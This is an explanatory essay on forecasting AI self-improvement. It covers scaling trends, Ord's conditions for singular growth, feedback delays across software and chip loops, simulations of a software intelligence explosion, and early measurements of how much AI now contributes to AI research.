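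GPT-4.5 had not broken the scaling law. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow drew a line through Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as the line predicted. Pretraining still improved models, but developers had found cheaper ways to do so.

A simple input model based on Ho and colleagues' estimates predicts the individual steps between GPT models badly. On their scale, tenfold compute adds 0.39 units and a year of better methods adds 0.30. Starting from GPT-4's score of 1.60, the model predicts 2.56 for GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09. Starting from GPT-4.5, it predicts at most 2.24 for GPT-5, which scored 2.65. The errors largely cancel over the whole period. If GPT-5 used three times as much training compute as GPT-4, a figure that few leading models of the time exceeded, the prediction from GPT-4 is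 2.50, compared with the actual 2.65. This test is lenient because Ho and colleagues based their estimates partly on models from the same period.

One difficulty is deciding which compute to count. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total compute for research and training rose. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only about 10% of that total in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues use the total, so GPT-5 is less of a counterexample to their model than to one based on final runs. When a large model writes training examples for a smaller one, it's also unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger one's.

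Separating post-training from pretraining produces a forecast that no trend model could give. Epoch AI reports an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and further increases would then require a much larger total budget. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that this pace could not last much more than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, used a similar argument to predict that growth in the time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027.

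The evidence does not yet show such a slowdown. METR instead found an acceleration at Anthropic, and faster growth in compute did not cause it. The prediction about post-training could still be correct if another source of progress, such as research done by AI, has more than made up for the loss.

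## How feedback delays and limits shape self-improvement

When AI systems do part of the research behind their successors, their current capability affects how fast capability grows. A model with capability as its only variable would still miss part of what sets the pace, because a better system speeds up progress only after someone has trained it and put it to work, and how long that takes depends on chips, training methods and factories. Suppose that Ashby and Barlow, the two invented developers, start with equally capable systems, and that every system they build can design a successor twice as capable as itself. Ashby can train a successor in three months, while Barlow needs a year. After a year, Ashby's best system is 16 times as capable as at the start, and Barlow's is twice as capable.

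Developers have always had to train their models, so past trends already include training delays. A forecast that extends those trends can ignore the delays as long as they stay the same. But in a feedback loop, progress can shorten the delays, and past trends can't be used to estimate how short they can get.

### From halving intervals to a theorem

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple explosion of this kind in 1985. In Ord's version, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the engineering. Once AI systems take over, each doubling also makes the engineers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The intervals are two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. (Yudkowsky's calculation about engineers who run on their own chips uses the same arithmetic, with a first interval of 18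 months.)

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later worked out that speed doesn't have to double with each generation for the total time to stay finite. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the intervals are 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the intervals are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Ten generations then take 5.9 years, a hundred take 10.4 and a thousand take 15, and the total has no upper limit.

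Ord turns this into a theorem. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Let T1, T2, T3 and so on be the generation times of successive rounds, and let G1, G2, G3 and so on be the gains in the measure. Growth is singular if and only if

T1 + T2 + T3 + … is finite, and G1 + G2 + G3 + … is infinite

The first condition allows infinitely many rounds to finish before some date, and the second ensures that those rounds raise the measure past every finite level. If the rounds stay too long for the first condition to hold, the measure remains finite at every date, however large the gains.

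In closed growth equations, every improvement feeds back at once, which makes the first condition easy to miss. Under dA/dt = A², starting from 1, A becomes infinite at time 1. If the gain of A² instead arrives once per unit of time, A is only 2 at time 1, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million at times 2 to 5. This growth is still super-exponential, but A is finite at every date. Super-exponential growth without a singularity was a narrow exception among closed equations, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal outcome once rounds of improvement take time.

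Suppose that each round doubles the measure. The table gives the month in which each round ends, for rounds that always take 12 months and for rounds that keep halving, with and without a shortest possible length of one month:

| Round | Measure afterwards | 12-month rounds | Halving, one-month floor | Halving, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 21 | 21 |
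| 4 | 16 | 48 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 60 | 23.5 | 23.25 |
| 6 | 64 | 72 | 24.5 | 23.63 |

After 24 months, the measure is 4 times its original level if every round takes 12 months, 32 times if each round takes half as long as the one before until round length reaches a floor, and infinite if there is no floor. The last two cases are identical for the first four rounds, so a forecaster who had watched the measure for 22 months would have no evidence about the floor.

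A minimum round length rules out a singularity but still allows very fast growth. After 36 months, the measure has grown 8-fold if every round takes 12 months, 256-fold if rounds halve in length until they reach three months, and 131,072-fold if they halve until they reach one month. For most practical purposes, the length of the shortest round matters more than whether growth is singular.

Two of Ord's examples show that singular growth, in which A becomes infinite at a finite time, can be much slower for a long time than growth that is not singular. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth round takes 1/n units of time. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after four rounds, at about time 2.1, but it never becomes infinite because the rounds shorten too slowly. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite at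 about time 101, but halfway there it has risen by only about 69.

Published trends usually report doubling times, which combine the length of a round of improvement with the size of its gain. A process that doubles a measure every one-second round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two-second round. If rounds stay the same length while their gains keep growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero without leading to a singularity. A chart of capability can therefore show progress speeding up without showing whether the rounds are getting shorter.

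### Where the delays come from

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, including the factories and the supply of raw materials. Each loop has its own delay:

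| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a leading model: about 3 months | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making new chips: many months | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | 80% | 10^5 |

The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict, and the last column is rougher still, but there are reasons for their order. Software research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If robots can do every job in a chip factory and its supply chain, twice as many robots can build about twice as many new robots, and any improvement in their design adds to that. The software loop is therefore the least certain to accelerate, even though it has the shortest delay.

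Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI developers have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. If that loop fades out, the other two could still produce an intelligence explosion, but it would start slowly. Even with equally capable AI, further progress could therefore take years longer if it has to wait for a factory to be built rather than for a training run to finish.

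Progress can shorten some of these delays. In an example from Forethought's analysis of the software loop, training takes two months and researchers find a method 30 times as efficient. They can use a factor of three to cut the training time to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. If researchers could repeat this indefinitely, generation times might shrink fast enough to meet Ord's first condition.

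Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and each loop probably has some minimum time. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

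In his sketch of the growth that would follow, capability grows exponentially while humans do the research. As AI takes over and the rounds get shorter, growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. A forecaster who fitted an explosive curve during the second stage could be right for a while but would be wrong about both later stages.

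People can also lengthen the rounds on purpose, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026. Suppose rounds have shortened to one month and each still doubles the measure. If every new system must then pass a two-week safety review before it does any research, growth over a year falls from 4,096-fold to 256-fold.

### A simulated software explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the software loop alone. Their simulation starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. From then on, the developer gets no more compute, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons.

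Davidson and Houlden assume that software had previously been doubling every three months and had contributed half of all AI progress, with growing compute contributing the rest. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. The simulation drew values for four quantities at random, within these limits:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
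|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when the number of AI researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The value in the second row determines whether progress accelerates. If it is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes more. Davidson and Houlden make this value fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.

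One estimate gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would. The probabilities of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from compute and software together, so three years of it require six years' worth of software progress.

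The middle values show how such a year might go. The first doubling of software takes about 11 days instead of three months. The next few get slightly faster, down to just under 10 days. After that, the approaching limits outweigh the feedback, and by the end of the year a doubling takes more than a month. Software doubles about 26 times, which amounts to a little over three years of AI progress. If the research labour had stayed at its initial level, with no benefit from better software, software would have doubled only about 11 times. In this case the loop more than doubles the year's progress, even though progress accelerates only for the first few months.

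Much depends on the figure of 1.2, which Davidson and Houlden derived from an estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raised this estimate to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable systems, and then to 4 to include gains after pretraining. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines for which to invent new algorithms, and to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before the simulation begins.

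Removing only the first adjustment would lower the final figure to about 0.6, and software progress would slow from the start. Some increase is reasonable, since a more capable researcher can be worth more than an extra copy of the old one, but its size is estimated from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. They also mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software explosion would last for more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

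In a separate version of the simulation, the developer has to retrain its systems from scratch, and it must use some of its software gains to halve training time each time the pace of progress doubles. The results hardly changed, but this version sets no minimum training time, and Ord considers a minimum likely.

A self-improvement loop could bring fast progress even if it slows down. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling of software takes a month and each later one takes about 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in ten months.

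### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

The dispute about software explosions is largely about what happens when research labour grows and compute doesn't. Davidson and Houlden treat the two as good substitutes. In their middle case, apart from an allowance for duplicated work, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. Whitfill and colleagues, in their forecast of a compute slowdown, assumed that extra labour makes no difference at all. If labour and compute both start at 1 and labour rises to 900, the possible rules give very different results:

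| Rule for research output | Output after labour rises 900-fold |
|---|---|
| √(labour × compute) | 30 |
| 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute) | 2 |
| The smaller of labour and compute | 1 |

The middle rule still allows some substitution, but adding labour can at most double output. The three rules agree exactly if labour and compute always grow together, so we can't tell which rule is right from years in which developers expanded both at similar rates.

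Researchers' opinions give some support to the idea that labour can substitute for compute. According to Davidson and Houlden, researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%, whereas the square-root rule implies 68% and the middle rule 82%. But working with fewer chips for the same staff is a much smaller change than directing 900 times the labour, which nobody has experience of doing.

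Forethought argues that researchers could get more out of a fixed supply of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Abundant AI labour could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and analyse the outcome more thoroughly. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

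OpenAI, however, was predicting how a method it had already chosen would behave at a larger scale. Finding a better method is harder if its advantage shows up only in large models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains were of this kind. On the other hand, Davidson and Houlden point out that more compute hasn't allowed more experiments at the largest scale, because the largest models have grown too. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought lowered its estimate of research returns from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

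Thinking 30 times as fast may speed up research by less than a factor of 30. Hutter considers an agent that speeds up while its environment does not. The agent has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less new information per unit of its own time. He suspects there may be a limit to what thought can do with limited information. To a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast as a person, a three-month training run would seem to last seven and a half years. That researcher would have a great advantage in proving theorems but a smaller one in finding out which training method works.

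### Faster systems and more intelligent ones

Davidson and Houlden convert greater speed, more copies and higher capability into one unit, the doubling of software. Hutter treats speed and intelligence as separate, since humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without simply being faster. If there is a best possible way to act, as there is in noughts and crosses, systems that have found it can differ only in speed and the information they have.

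Extra computation can still make a system more intelligent if its algorithm uses that computation well. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms give better results the longer they run, but tend to level off below the best possible result on realistic learning problems. This is one reason to take seriously his doubt that intelligence could explode on fixed computing resources. In his imagined society of software agents, he expects only new inventions, art and fashions, and perhaps sudden collapses.

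Davidson and Houlden's results conflict with this less than they seem to. Their simulation also holds compute fixed, but three years of progress in one year is a finite gain, and they expect it to run out. They roughly equate three years of progress with a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Because they use a single unit, their results don't show how much of that increase would appear as intelligence and how much as speed or numbers. The difference might not matter to an employer, but it would matter a great deal for a problem that a thousand ordinary researchers could not solve in any amount of time.

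### How high the ceilings are

Besides the ceilings on hardware, algorithms and data, Ord lists limits on any possible intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to gain knowledge, and some chaotic systems may be impossible to predict. But an intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached these limits, perhaps because of some weakness in the system that started it.

Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm and about a million-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, the least energy a conventional computer must use to erase a bit of information. Improving beyond 100-fold would require new kinds of chips, and developing them would add delays. Hutter writes that computing can grow by turning a fixed amount of matter into better computers, until no better computer is possible, or by turning more matter into computers,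 until the accessible matter runs out.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for better software by comparing AI with the brain. They assume that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning and that the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They think improving on the brain might raise efficiency by a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10. One reason is that the brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but only about a billion seconds of experience, far too little for that many connections by the standard developers use for language models.

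They admit the estimate involves a lot of guesswork. It is also an estimate of what some algorithm could achieve, and neural networks may fall well short of that. An AI system that is good at improving neural networks might run out of such improvements without ever finding the better algorithm.

Training data could also limit self-improvement. Davidson and Houlden expect gains from better data, because people spend only part of the day learning and much of their material is badly organised. They think choosing and presenting the material better could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient. Ord is concerned with information missing from the material, such as skills that people can't put into words and facts that depend on a particular setting. Better selection can't recover information that nobody has recorded, so a system would have to gather it from the world, often no faster than real-world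 events happen.

Tasks without checkable answers are a further difficulty, because much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning on problems where a program can verify the result. Ord warns that performance may level off on other tasks. A system could then be superb at programming but no better than a person at judging which of two policies is wiser.

If some tasks can't be checked automatically, the effect on the self-improvement loop depends on which tasks those are. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. If AI research needs only the narrow ones, the loop can continue while most other work changes little. But if choosing good research questions requires judgement that nobody can score automatically, the loop slows down. METR's failure to get useful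 evaluation designs from AI models suggests that at least some research still requires such judgement.

### How strong the loop is now

AI already does a substantial share of the work at leading developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots in 2023 to using agents that write entire files. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

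The share of work AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up the work overall. If AI did 26% of the existing work instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual pace, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger if AI also ran useful experiments that people wouldn't have had time for, or smaller if people spent long hours checking the results.

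Spending figures have the same weakness. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but it measures an input to research.

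The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, offers a way to compare the results of people and AI agents. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to put the human effort for each 1% gain in speed at roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. AI agents have made only small contributions so far, although the test started from a program that people had already improved 78 times.

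*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with a harvest. A robot that can't reach above the low branches saves the pickers some time, but only once, because the remaining apples are all out of its reach. The harvest would keep speeding up only if each new robot reached higher than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the loop as a whole. They ask whether capabilities would keep accelerating if inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute, stopped growing. The answer depends on elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect further research directly, usually by leaving harder problems, and also indirectly, by making AI more capable and therefore more useful to researchers. The condition for acceleration is

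direct effect + (algorithms to capability × capability to research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the two links in the bracket are 0.8 and 0.9. The total is 1.12, and progress accelerates. If a shortage of compute for experiments halves the last link, the total falls to 0.76 and progress slows. Because the links multiply, a single bottleneck can weaken the whole loop, so progress that is accelerating now can slow later.

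Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point of capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for self-improvement to sustain acceleration by itself. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough, but that it appears to be getting stronger. They equate a doubling of efficiency with 4.5 index points, so each doubling would have to raise research productivity by 88%, but raises it by 47%. If the number of people and chips stopped growing, and productivity fed fully into the pace of research, each doubling would take about 27% longer than the last.

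The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it may be far from the true value. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's co-writers call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while a company keeps adding chips and staff, so the roughly twofold acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic does not necessarily contradict the estimate. AI assistance could double the pace of progress once without increasing it further. Ord points out that a constant speed-up can be dangerous too, since research at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year.

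Outsiders can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time gain in speed without figures that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord suggests requiring developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
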